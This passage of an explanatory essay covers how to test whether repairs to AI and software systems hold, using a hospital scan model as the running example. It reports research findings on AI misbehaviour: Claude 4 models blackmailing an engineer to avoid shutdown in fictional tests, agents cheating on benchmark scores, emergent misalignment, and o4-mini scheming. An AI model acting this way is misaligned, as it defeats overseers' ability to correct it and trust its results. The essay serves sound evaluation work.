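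Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the original adaptive stress testing method tended to find crashes that no car could have avoided, and to keep finding the same types of failure. Building knowledge about driving into the search produced a more varied set. To reduce computation, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first looked for failures in a simplified simulator, then used them to guide the search in a realistic one.

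Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to search for regressions. They ran ACAS X and TCAS, the older system it was to replace, side by side, and rewarded the algorithm when one failed and the other did not. Searches of 2,700 encounters in each direction found 28 routes where only the new system failed and 39 where only the old one did. The new system was safer overall but had its own failures. For example, it gave fewer unnecessary warnings partly because it warned pilots later, which sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. A repair can introduce a similar trade-off, which testers may miss unless they look for cases where the old version did better.

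### Hard cases for language models

When the system under test is a language model, testers can automate the search by having a second model write variations on the conversation that failed. They run the variations on the repaired model, score its answers, and ask for more variations like the ones that produced the worst answers. Harder test cases can make a large difference, as the new attacks did in the US AI Safety Institute's tests. Like the aircraft search, this procedure finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are.

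Researchers have recently tried to estimate those frequencies too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are far too rare for random testing but can still occur when enough people use a model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses importance sampling to draw inputs that are more likely to produce a particular output, then reweights the results. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes combining several sampling distributions, which could help when a model can fail in several unrelated ways.

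*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require designing a new distribution. The method starts many answers with the original model, pauses at intervals, and uses signals from inside the model to identify partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. It then uses more of the test budget to continue those answers. In a method of this kind, weights correct the estimate for this uneven effort. For example, if a partial answer with a weight of 1 in 1,000 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 1 in 10,000. If four of them end in failure, they add 4 in 10,000 to the estimated failure rate. Liu and colleagues report that the method is more efficient and reliable than random sampling on safety-related tasks.

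These estimates are not yet a class error rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, for instance, estimates how often a model fails on one fixed prompt. Testers would have to repeat this over many prompts and weight each result by how often users send similar prompts. Some methods are also biased. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found that estimates based on simplified assumptions about a model's internal activity tended to be too high for rare events. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it could still lead a team to reject a good repair.

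### Ordering the tests after an update

Even when testers know which group of cases to check, they can often find regressions sooner by checking the most suspicious cases first. Srinivasan and Raphael's method, RiskBlend, ranks cases after a model update by combining four signals:

- how close the case is to known regressions;
- how much the predicted probability changed;
- whether the prediction crossed, or came close to, the line between yes and no;
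- how much the similar cases in the training data changed.

In tests, RiskBlend found regressions earlier than every competing method in all 80 combinations of four datasets, five kinds of model and four kinds of update. On hospital-readmission data, the average regression appeared about 8% of the way down RiskBlend's list, compared with about 23% for the best-known method based on the new model's own uncertainty and halfway down in random order.

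Most of the benefit came from checking whether predictions had crossed the line between yes and no. Removing that signal lowered the score by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing closeness to known regressions lowered it by at most 0.02, and removing either of the other two signals made almost no difference or improved the result slightly. This is unsurprising, because all four datasets have yes-or-no answers, so every regression must involve a changed answer. A tester could check all the changed answers first. None of the methods compared did this, so the study doesn't show how much the other signals would add to that rule.

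Srinivasan and Raphael also tested their method only on tables of data and on updates they created themselves. The method needs labelled cases that already show some regressions. For the hospital, the comparison of old and new answers is the part most worth adopting. As with any search, the error rate among the top-ranked cases is a poor estimate of the error rate in use.

### The next failure

A test plan that concentrates on the last failure can miss the next one. Suppose engineers had not followed up their theory about the patient's position, and so had not found the 200 ordinary scans of patients lying flat that the original model misread each year. Neyman allocation without a harm weight puts 924 ordinary scans in a test of 1,000, which gives about an 85% chance of including at least one such misread scan. With a harm weight of 50, the test has only 196 ordinary scans, and the chance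 falls to 33%. Testers would also have to notice what the misread scan had in common with others like it.

The usual answer is to reserve a fixed share of the tests for open search. Someone has to choose this share by judgement, because Neyman allocation assigns no tests to a group that nobody has named. Fixing the share in advance prevents the team from using the reserve for more tests of the failure class when those tests go badly.

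However, a reserve made up only of random tests can easily miss a rare failure. The hospital would need to check nearly 1,500 random ordinary scans to have a 95% chance of including at least one misread scan of a patient lying flat. If an algorithm or an experienced radiographer could pick out scans on which this failure was 20 times as common, checking 100 of those would give a better than 95% chance. If they chose badly, those 100 scans might reveal nothing. Splitting the reserve between random and directed tests guards against both problems, and the random half also helps to estimate the overall error rate.

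The hospital might therefore check 500 scans from the failure class, 150 from closely related classes, 150 on which the old and new models disagree, and 200 in open search. There would be little reason to check more than 500 from the failure class unless the acceptance criterion required it. At the old error rate, checking 804 portable scans instead of 500 would reduce the standard error of the portable error rate only from 1.8 percentage points to 1.4, while adding those 304 checks to the open search would more than double its size.

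## How many passed tests are enough

The hospital plans to check 500 scans from the failure class. Whether that is enough depends on the hospital's acceptance criterion. Suppose the hospital requires 95% confidence that the error rate on this class is below 2%, a tenth of the original model's 20%.

### The zero-failure plan

The simplest plan is to test n portable scans, chosen at random, and accept the model only if it reads every one correctly. If the true error rate is p and the results are independent, the chance of n correct readings in a row is (1 − p)^n. The hospital wants a model at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

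(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. For a limit of 2%, this approximation gives 150 tests, and the exact answer is 149. A limit of 1% requires 299 tests, and 0.1% requires 2,995.

The result applies only to the mix of scans in the sample. If few of the 149 scans are blurred, passing is weak evidence that the model reads blurred scans well, so the worst credible conditions need their own sample and limit. For the blurred scans of patients lying flat with tubes in place, the hospital might set the limit at the radiologists' error rate of 10%. The model then has to read 29 such scans without a mistake. A model with the 8% error rate in the earlier example would pass this test only about 9% of the time.

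### Rejecting a good repair

The same problem affects the main test. A repaired model with a true error rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the hospital's 2% limit, passes the 149-scan plan only about 47% of the time. The hospital can give such a model a better chance by using a longer test that allows some mistakes. Under all the plans below, a model at the 2% limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Mistakes allowed | Scans tested | Chance of passing if true error is 0.5% | Chance of passing if true error is 1% |
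|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% | 39% |
| 3 | 386 | 87% | 46% |
| 4 | 456 | 92% | 52% |

The 456-scan plan leaves 44 of the 500 scans for the harshest conditions. It rejects a very good repair only 8% of the time, but it still rejects almost half of the models whose error rate is 1%. The acceptance criterion should therefore state both the chance of accepting a model whose error rate is at the limit and the chance of rejecting a model the hospital would want.

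The hospital also has to choose its plan before testing starts. Suppose it begins with the 149-scan plan, sees one mistake, and then switches to the plan that allows one mistake in 236. A model at the limit now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 4.9% to 7.5%.

### Testing again after another repair

If the model fails, the developer will probably retrain it and ask for another test. The hospital could repeat the 149-scan plan on new scans, but a team that keeps doing this will eventually pass even if retraining never improves the model. A model exactly at the 2% limit passes about once in 20 tries, so in ten independent tries it passes at least once about 40% of the time. This can happen without anyone cheating, because each retrained version looks like a new model that deserves a fresh start.

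Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, examined this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The owner wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. By Littlewood and Wright's method, this takes 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. One proposal was that if the software failed, engineers should fix the fault and then run exactly the same test again. This ignores the failure, even though a failure early in the test suggests that the software is poor. The proposal seems strict because it also gives no credit for earlier successes.

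Their first rule counts all the tests since the beginning. With one failure, the software needs 6,635 demands in total, and with two it needs 8,402. If it fails on demand 1,000, it must therefore complete another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the original test required. If it fails on the last demand of the original test, it needs only 2,033 more.

If the model makes one mistake, the hospital needs to test it on 236 scans in total. A model that misreads the tenth scan would have to read another 226 correctly, but one that misreads the 140th would need only 96 more. The second test is as long as the first if the mistake comes on the 87th scan.

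Littlewood and Wright prefer a rule that never shortens the next test. They object that 99% confidence in a limit leaves a 1% chance that the failure rate is higher, without indicating how much higher. They would instead require a high probability that the software will handle a stated number of future demands without failing. For 46 future demands and a probability of 99%, the first test is again 4,602 demands. If the software fails once, even on the last demand of that test, it needs at least 4,627 more.

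This suits a reactor better than a hospital. If every error rate was equally likely before testing, 149 correct readings give a 95% probability that only the next seven portable scans will be read correctly, and the hospital takes that many in little more than a day. A limit on the error rate makes more sense for the hospital because it can tolerate a few mistakes.

Both rules assume that fixing the software leaves its failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that this is pessimistic if the repair succeeds but optimistic if it does harm, and they could not find an easy way to model a harmful repair. Retraining can change a model's behaviour widely, so accepting a retrained model after only 96 more scans would be hard to justify.

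The hospital can avoid that assumption by dividing its 5% risk among the attempts, for example by allowing 2.5% on the first, 1.25% on the second, 0.625% on the third, and so on. The chance of accepting any version at or above the limit then stays below 5%, however many versions the hospital tests. With this split, the zero-failure plans for the first three attempts require 183, 217 and 252 scans, all new held-out variants.

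The three approaches differ even if the hospital allows only one retry. A model that stays at the 2% limit has a 9.6% chance of passing if the hospital repeats the 149-scan plan, 7.5% under Littlewood and Wright's first rule, and 3.7% if the hospital divides the risk. However, dividing the risk makes the first test harder for a good model to pass. If the model's true error rate is 0.5%, its chance of passing that test falls from 47% to 40%. The hospital can reduce this problem by using longer plans that allow some mistakes and dividing the risk among them in the same way.

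### Taking earlier evidence into account

95% confidence means that the plan accepts a model with an error rate at the limit at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that a model that passes is good. Suppose developers submit 100 repaired models, of which ten have an error rate of 0.5% and 90 have an error rate of 2%, which is the limit. The 149-scan plan accepts about five of the ten good models and about four of the other 90. Almost half of the accepted models are no better than the limit, because most of the repairs were poor.

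To estimate how likely a particular model is to be good, the hospital needs to decide before the test which error rates it considers plausible. Bayesian inference represents that view as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Wright used a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely. This prior is convenient, but few people would believe it, since it implies a 50% chance that the software fails on more than half of all demands.

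Conservative Bayesian inference works from a partial prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as being 50% sure that the class error rate is at most 0.5%. Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that least supports the claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews the basic result for tests without a failure.

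If the model is good, the most pessimistic prior puts its error rate at exactly 0.5%, where a good model is most likely to fail a test. If the model isn't good, the prior puts the rate just above the 2% limit, where a bad model is most likely to pass. After n correct readings, the probability that the error rate is within the limit is then at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Here ε is the 0.5% target, b is the 2% limit, and θ is the assessor's initial confidence that the model meets the target. An assessor who starts 50% confident needs 194 correct readings to reach a probability of 95%. One who starts 20% confident needs 286, and one who starts 80% confident needs 103.

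The last figure is lower than the ordinary plan's 149 because the assessor's confidence has replaced some of the tests. That confidence needs its own evidence. A record of how often the developer's earlier repairs worked could be a reasonable basis for it, but the developer's belief in this repair would be a poor one.

Under Littlewood and Wright's second rule, one failure raises the number of test demands required from 4,602 to 9,229. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recalculated both figures with priors that agreed with the rule's uniform prior on only a few ranges of failure rates. The requirement rose to roughly 39,000 to 47,000 demands without a failure, and roughly 52,000 to 63,000 with one. Most of the original rule's apparent efficiency therefore came from the detailed shape of its prior,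 which Littlewood and Wright had chosen because they had no better information.

With some priors, no number of later successes is enough after a failure. Suppose an assessor has some confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. The most pessimistic reading is that the software either never fails or fails more often than that. A single failure rules out the first possibility, so that confidence no longer helps. Even an infinite run of successes then cannot establish the claim, unless the assessor also stated some confidence in another range of rates low enough to support it. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result, which may seem absurdly cautious, reflects how little the assessor was prepared to state.

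### A new system that should be better

People often justify a new system by comparing it with the one it replaces. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), Littlewood, Salako and colleagues worked out how strong a claim about reliability such an argument can support.

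In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After the new system handles 1,000 demands without failing, its expected failure rate is at most 1.04 in 1,000. After 10,000, this bound is about 1 in 1,000, and further successes cannot lower it. The assessor said only that the new system was no worse, so the most pessimistic possibility is that the two are equally reliable. To lower the bound further, the assessor needs evidence that the old system may have been much better than 1 in 1,000.

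This argument is useless for the hospital's failure class. The old model misread 20% of portable scans, so even certainty that the new model is no worse would show only that it misreads at most 20%. The argument could be more useful for showing that the repair hasn't made the model worse on other scans, where matching the old model is enough. But the result applies only if the new model passes every test, and even a good model will misread some ordinary scans. The hospital could therefore use it only for rare and serious mistakes, such as missing a collapsed lung.

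Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is better. Successful tests soon rule out a terrible system but take much longer to rule out a mediocre one. If the repair would have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one, the new system is better, but a run of successes is less reassuring. In one of their examples, the worst-case expected failure rate after 10,000 successes is 1.4 in 10,000, while the old distribution would give about 0.8 in 10,000.

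### Tests that pass or fail together

All the plans so far assume that each result is independent of the others. That is doubtful if the hospital tests several scans of the same patient, because whatever makes one hard to read may affect them all. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model this with two numbers: x, the chance that a test fails, and λ, the chance that a failure follows another failure. The chance of n successes in a row is:

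(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, one failure does not make the next more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first and the formula reduces to 1 − x, so 149 successes are no stronger evidence than one. The table applies the formula to a model at the hospital's 2% limit.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing the 149-scan plan |
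|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 5% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 100% | 98% |

If half of all failures are followed by another, the hospital needs 292 correct readings to bring the chance back down to 5%. In practice it won't know λ, because a run with no failures gives it no data on how failures cluster.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao found that a long run of successes can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. If the tests are independent, a fairly reliable system should fail occasionally, so a very long run without failures may make it more likely that the tests are nearly all alike and the system is worse than it seems. This happens only if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, so someone who starts with little reason to trust a system may be unable to gain confidence in it by repeating similar tests.

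Testers of language models often have a model write 100 paraphrases of one prompt. If the failure depends on the situation the prompt describes, the repaired model will tend to pass or fail all 100 together. The paraphrases can show whether the repair depends on particular wording, but they cover only one situation.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for such groups. If each group has m members and the correlation within a group is ρ, the number of independent tests is about:

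total tests / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose testers write 15 paraphrases of each of ten prompts, and the correlation is 0.5. The 150 tests are worth about 19 independent ones. If the model passes them all, the testers can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 15%, compared with 2% for 150 independent tests. Counting only the ten original prompts is more cautious and raises that limit to about 26%. The hospital should similarly count patients instead of scans, or take one scan from each patient.

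### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Because a language model's answers vary, testers may run each prompt many times, but repeating one prompt can miss failures that occur only on others. Suppose two chatbots both fail in 1% of conversations. The first has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt, while the second always fails on 1 prompt in 100 and never on the rest. If testers pick one prompt at random and run it 100 times, the first chatbot has a 63% chance of failing at least once, but the second has only a 1% chance. If they run 100 different random prompts once each, both have a 63% chance of failing at least once.

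The 149-test plan therefore works for a model whose answers vary if each test uses a new prompt, drawn at random from the failure class, and runs it once. Running 15 prompts ten times each does not count as 150 tests, because the extra runs only improve the estimate of how often the model fails on those 15 prompts.

Repeated runs are still useful when users can try again. If a user might ask the same question ten times and one bad answer would do serious harm, testers can run each prompt ten times and count the ten runs as one test. The model fails that test if any answer is bad. The 2% limit then applies to the share of prompts that produce at least one bad answer in ten runs, which is much stricter than allowing 2% of all answers to be bad.

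### Failures too rare to test directly

The zero-failure plan needs about 3/p tests, so it becomes impractical when p is small. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

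At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet could cover the distance in less than three years. But the calculation holds only if the cars, software and roads stay the same throughout and every mile carries the same independent risk. Waymo's school-bus defect began with a software release, so miles driven before that release would have been poor evidence about the cars after it. A death rate also combines many kinds of failure, so it would reveal little about a repair to one of them.

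Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Testers have to add assumptions to support stronger claims. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling, drawing answers from an unsafe version of the language model. They report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers to a prompt, whereas the zero-failure plan would need about 30,000 answers to show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000. But their estimate covers only one prompt, and under-coverage remains a risk.

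Testers can also forecast rare failures from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a few hundred prompts and estimate the probability that each one produces the bad behaviour. Even if no answer in the test is bad, some prompts will have higher probabilities than others. The method converts each of the ten highest probabilities, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores tend to lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Testers can extend that line to forecast how likely the worst prompt among many thousands is to produce the behaviour.

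The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this mainly on the company's own models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 in their misuse tests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for this measure, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The highest probabilities were therefore more informative than the average.

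A factor of ten is a large margin for a safety decision, but a forecast can still be a useful warning that a test with no failures is misleading. If each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of finding none, but 100,000 prompts in deployment will almost certainly produce at least one.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in use, so their forecasts do not cover attackers who change their approach after each refusal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) suggests that this assumption matters, because its estimates of the probability that language models would use extreme amounts of computing resources varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. Most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts also concerned the probability of a specific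 harmful sentence, which is easier to measure than whether an answer is harmful. They never extrapolated to more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, because checking larger forecasts would have been too expensive.

A repair may suppress the known failure but leave a second, much rarer one with a different cause. The ten highest probabilities in the test may then all come from traces of the first failure, and a line through them would not reveal the second. A good forecast is therefore weak evidence for accepting a repair, although a bad one is still a good reason to reject it.

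If testers can't show that a system fails rarely enough, its operator can add safeguards so that less depends on it. The reactor software that Littlewood and Wright describe had to meet a failure limit of only 1 in 1,000 because other safeguards, including a simple backup system, stood behind it. Suppose the hospital wants no more than 0.2% of portable scans to end in a wrong diagnosis. If it relied on the model alone, the model would have to read 1,497 test scans without a mistake. If a radiologist also reads every portable scan and catches nine out of ten of the model's mistakes, a 2% limit for the model is enough, and the zero-failure plan again needs only 149 scans. The hospital would have to measure that nine-in-ten figure on scans that the model misreads, because radiologists may find those scans difficult too.

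## Whether the repair holds beyond the cases tested

Even if the repaired model passes the hospital's longer plan, misreading only 3 of 456 portable scans, the hospital could still be wrong to rely on it. The developer may have fitted the repair to scans it already knew, retraining may have made the model worse at reading other scans, or the test scans may have been easier than those that arrive from the wards. Testing more scans of the same kind would not reveal any of these problems.

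### Repairs that fit only the known cases

Retraining rewards a model for reading its training examples correctly, whichever features it uses. The hospital's 400 known misread scans may share features that have nothing to do with the fault. For instance, if most came from one ward whose machine prints a label in the corner, the model may learn to treat scans with that label differently. It could then read all 400 correctly and still fail on portable scans from other wards.

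Held-out variants can show whether the repair holds beyond the cases tested because nobody used them in the repair. Someone outside the repair team should collect or write them, using the definition of the failure class. Engineers who have just added faint scans to the training data will tend to think of faint scans when they write tests. The hospital's safest source is portable scans taken after the developer finished training, since the developer can't have used them. Chatbot testers usually have to write new conversations, so who writes them matters more.

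Held-out variants are no longer a reliable test once the developer sees the results. A developer that learns which scans the model misread can train on them or on similar ones. A developer that sees only the overall score can still test many versions on the same scans and submit the one that scored best, which may only have been lucky. The hospital therefore needs a final set of scans that was not used to choose the version.

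### Redwood's adversarial training

In adversarial training, people or programs search for cases where a model fails and add them to its training data to repair it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, that tested how reliable this method could make a model. One language model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Letting an injury through counted as a failure.

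The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote 1,492 examples meant to fool it, and another language model paraphrased such examples to produce 12,514 more. Finally, the contractors produced another 4,904 using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers trained a new classifier after each round.

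Contractors took about twice as long to find a failure in the final classifier as in the original. The average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. This is a real improvement, but an attacker with the tool would still find about nine failures in four hours, down from about 18.

The researchers also collected 100,033 ordinary excerpts, of which 2,447 contained injuries. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of these. The training therefore did no visible damage, but this test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the original classifier missed only two. The low miss rate was due in large part to a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless excerpts.

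Later that year, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* judged the original announcement too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples, and blatant failures remained. A researcher took about 40 minutes to find a sentence that plainly described a violent death but that the classifier gave a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising features typical of the contractors' examples. Many contractors had reused simple tactics, and most of their examples were borderline cases.

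The final test used new examples, but they came from the same tool and the same kind of contractor as the training examples, so they were a weak test of whether the repair would hold on other kinds of cases. The classifier was tiny by current standards, so its failures are poor evidence about what today's models can learn, but the weakness in the test design doesn't depend on the size of the model.

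### Recent repairs to language models

Some recent repairs carry over to new cases. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for small open models with ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks (sets of test questions) without seeing the questions. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the model trained with the agents' top-scoring method did better on the hidden benchmark than the untreated model. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

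Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to examine further. They acknowledged that this made the benchmark a validation set and used Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations, as the final test. The chosen methods beat the untreated models on almost every failure and conversation length. However, the conversations had at most five turns, and beating an untreated model is a much weaker requirement than meeting an acceptance criterion. The study also shows why testers should guard the scores against cheating. The researchers monitored 1,601 of the agents' attempts and excluded the 2.4% that cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

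Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had less success when it trained on cases close to its test. Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour in the test only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, and to about 1% with more of this data. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out audits.

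Kutasov and colleagues got better results from a dataset much less like the test. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This dataset produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment. The researchers warn that training on near-copies of a test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They still consider it sensible for a narrow fault, such as one specific way of tricking a model.

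OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker transfer from a different repair, an extra stage of training on documents about well-behaved AI. The effect was clear in tests close to the training material and weaker in tests less like it. In ordinary chat tests, models trained on documents about badly behaved AI improved about as much as those trained on the good examples. If the researchers had compared the repaired model only with the old one, they could have wrongly attributed this improvement to the good examples. Where resources allow, developers should therefore also compare the repair with a dummy repair, meaning the same amount of training on material that shouldn't fix the fault.

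A repair can also work on general questions but fail on cases that resemble the source of the fault. Earlier research found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried to repair such models with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to the standard test questions. When the researchers asked it to put its answers in a code template like those in the bad training data, the rate of harmful answers was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. That average is still low, but most of the failures came from two of the eight questions, where the rate was higher.

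The difference was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmless conversations into the training data from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard conditions and 22.3% of the time with the code template. The researchers created these faults deliberately and on a small scale, so the rates do not apply to commercial models. They still consider the repairs useful because the repairs reduced harmful behaviour overall.

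Anthropic's training on similar scenarios worked on cases close to the training examples and failed on more distant ones, while GPT-4o's repair failed on cases close to the source of the fault. Held-out variants should therefore include both near and distant cases. The hospital could test scans from the same ward and machine as the original incident, and scans from a newly bought machine.

### Counting what the repair breaks

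A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, so it is a regression on a single case. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in the error rate depends only on the difference between them:

new error rate − old error rate = (negative flips − positive flips) / cases tested

Suppose the repair leaves the error rate on the hospital's 98,000 ordinary scans at exactly 1%. The results could still look like this:

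| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 96,320 | 700 |
| Old model wrong | 700 | 280 |

Each model misreads 980 scans, but 700 patients a year would get a wrong reading that the old model would have got right. Another 700 would get a correct reading instead of a wrong one. If all mistakes did equal harm, the hospital would have lost nothing on balance. But the new mistakes may be more serious, and doctors who have learned when to doubt the old model won't know when to doubt the new one.

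*NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) measures flips with two rates. The repair rate is the share of the old model's wrong answers that the new model gets right, and the break rate is the share of its right answers that the new model gets wrong. Right answers usually far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small break rate matters. On the hospital's ordinary scans, a break rate of 1% would cancel a repair rate of 99%.

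Their method, NeuRecover, adjusts selected internal weights instead of fully retraining the model. To choose them, it compares versions of the model saved during its original training and looks for weights that affect cases that got worse between versions, leaving out those that affect cases that got better. The researchers compared it with ordinary retraining and with Arachne, an earlier method that also adjusts selected weights. In one experiment, an image model had to stop mistaking cats for dogs. It had 448 such failures on average and classified about 7,458 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly.

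| Method | Target failures fixed | Correct pictures broken | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 35.9% (about 161) | 12.7% (about 945) | −0.48 points |
| Arachne | 37.6% (about 168) | 6.5% (about 483) | −2.27 points |
| NeuRecover | 12.4% (about 56) | 1.8% (about 131) | −0.41 points |

Retraining and NeuRecover changed overall accuracy by almost the same amount, but retraining caused about seven times as many negative flips. It offset most of them by correcting errors on images that were not repair targets. Tokui and colleagues call this a shuffling effect. Because NeuRecover was more conservative, it also left nearly nine in ten of the target failures uncorrected. When the aim was only to fix as many mistakes as possible, retraining gave higher accuracy on every dataset and model in the comparison.

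Some of the changes in the system's answers probably had nothing to do with the repair. Retraining started from scratch, and a new random start can change some answers by itself. Developers can measure this effect by retraining once without the repair data and counting the answers that change.

### Why zero regressions is a poor target

Customers may ask for a repair that breaks nothing. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to provide one at Fujitsu, using a simplified version of NeuRecover on a model that sorted pictures of cars into seven classes. They distinguished between keeping overall accuracy from falling and keeping every correct answer in the target group correct. They ran each of 66 combinations of settings ten times.

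For partly hidden cars, the repair method kept overall accuracy from falling but did not avoid negative flips. For front and rear views, it avoided both problems, but accuracy improved only slightly, and even less when the mix of pictures changed between training and repair. When the method was required to rule out every regression in both the training and test data, it often fixed only one case or none, and sometimes left the model almost unchanged.

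Even these results may overstate how well the repair works, because Nakagawa and colleagues present the settings that produced the fewest regressions on the test pictures, and the best of many attempts usually does worse on new data. They acknowledge that preventing regressions on unseen cases is inherently difficult, since engineers can work only with known ones. They still see value in protecting known cases because customers may want assurance that at least the problems they have reported will stay fixed.

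The hospital should therefore limit negative flips according to the harm they do. It can estimate how many there are from the 150 scans in its plan on which the old and new models disagree. Because the model answers only yes or no, each disagreement is either a positive or a negative flip. Suppose the models disagree on 1,400 ordinary scans in a year's records, and 90 of a random 150 of these are negative flips. A split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if the two kinds were equally common. The hospital would estimate 840 negative flips and 560 positive ones, which means the new model would make 280 more mistakes a year than the old one.

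A test can also miss damage if it passes any repair not shown to be harmful. Chen and colleagues rejected a repair if its results on general tests were worse than the original model's by more than statistical error could explain. That rule is reasonable for screening many methods quickly. But on a test of 500 questions with a score of 70%, the margin of error is about four points either way, so a repair that lowered accuracy by two points would usually pass. Before people rely on the system, the developer should have to show that any loss is smaller than a stated limit.

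Later training can also weaken the repair. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to train o4-mini to stop acting covertly, then gave it further training in skills such as coding. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8% after this further training. The rate had been 8.7% before the repair, so most of the improvement remained. The developer should still rerun the held-out tests after every later change to the model.

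### Models that recognise a test

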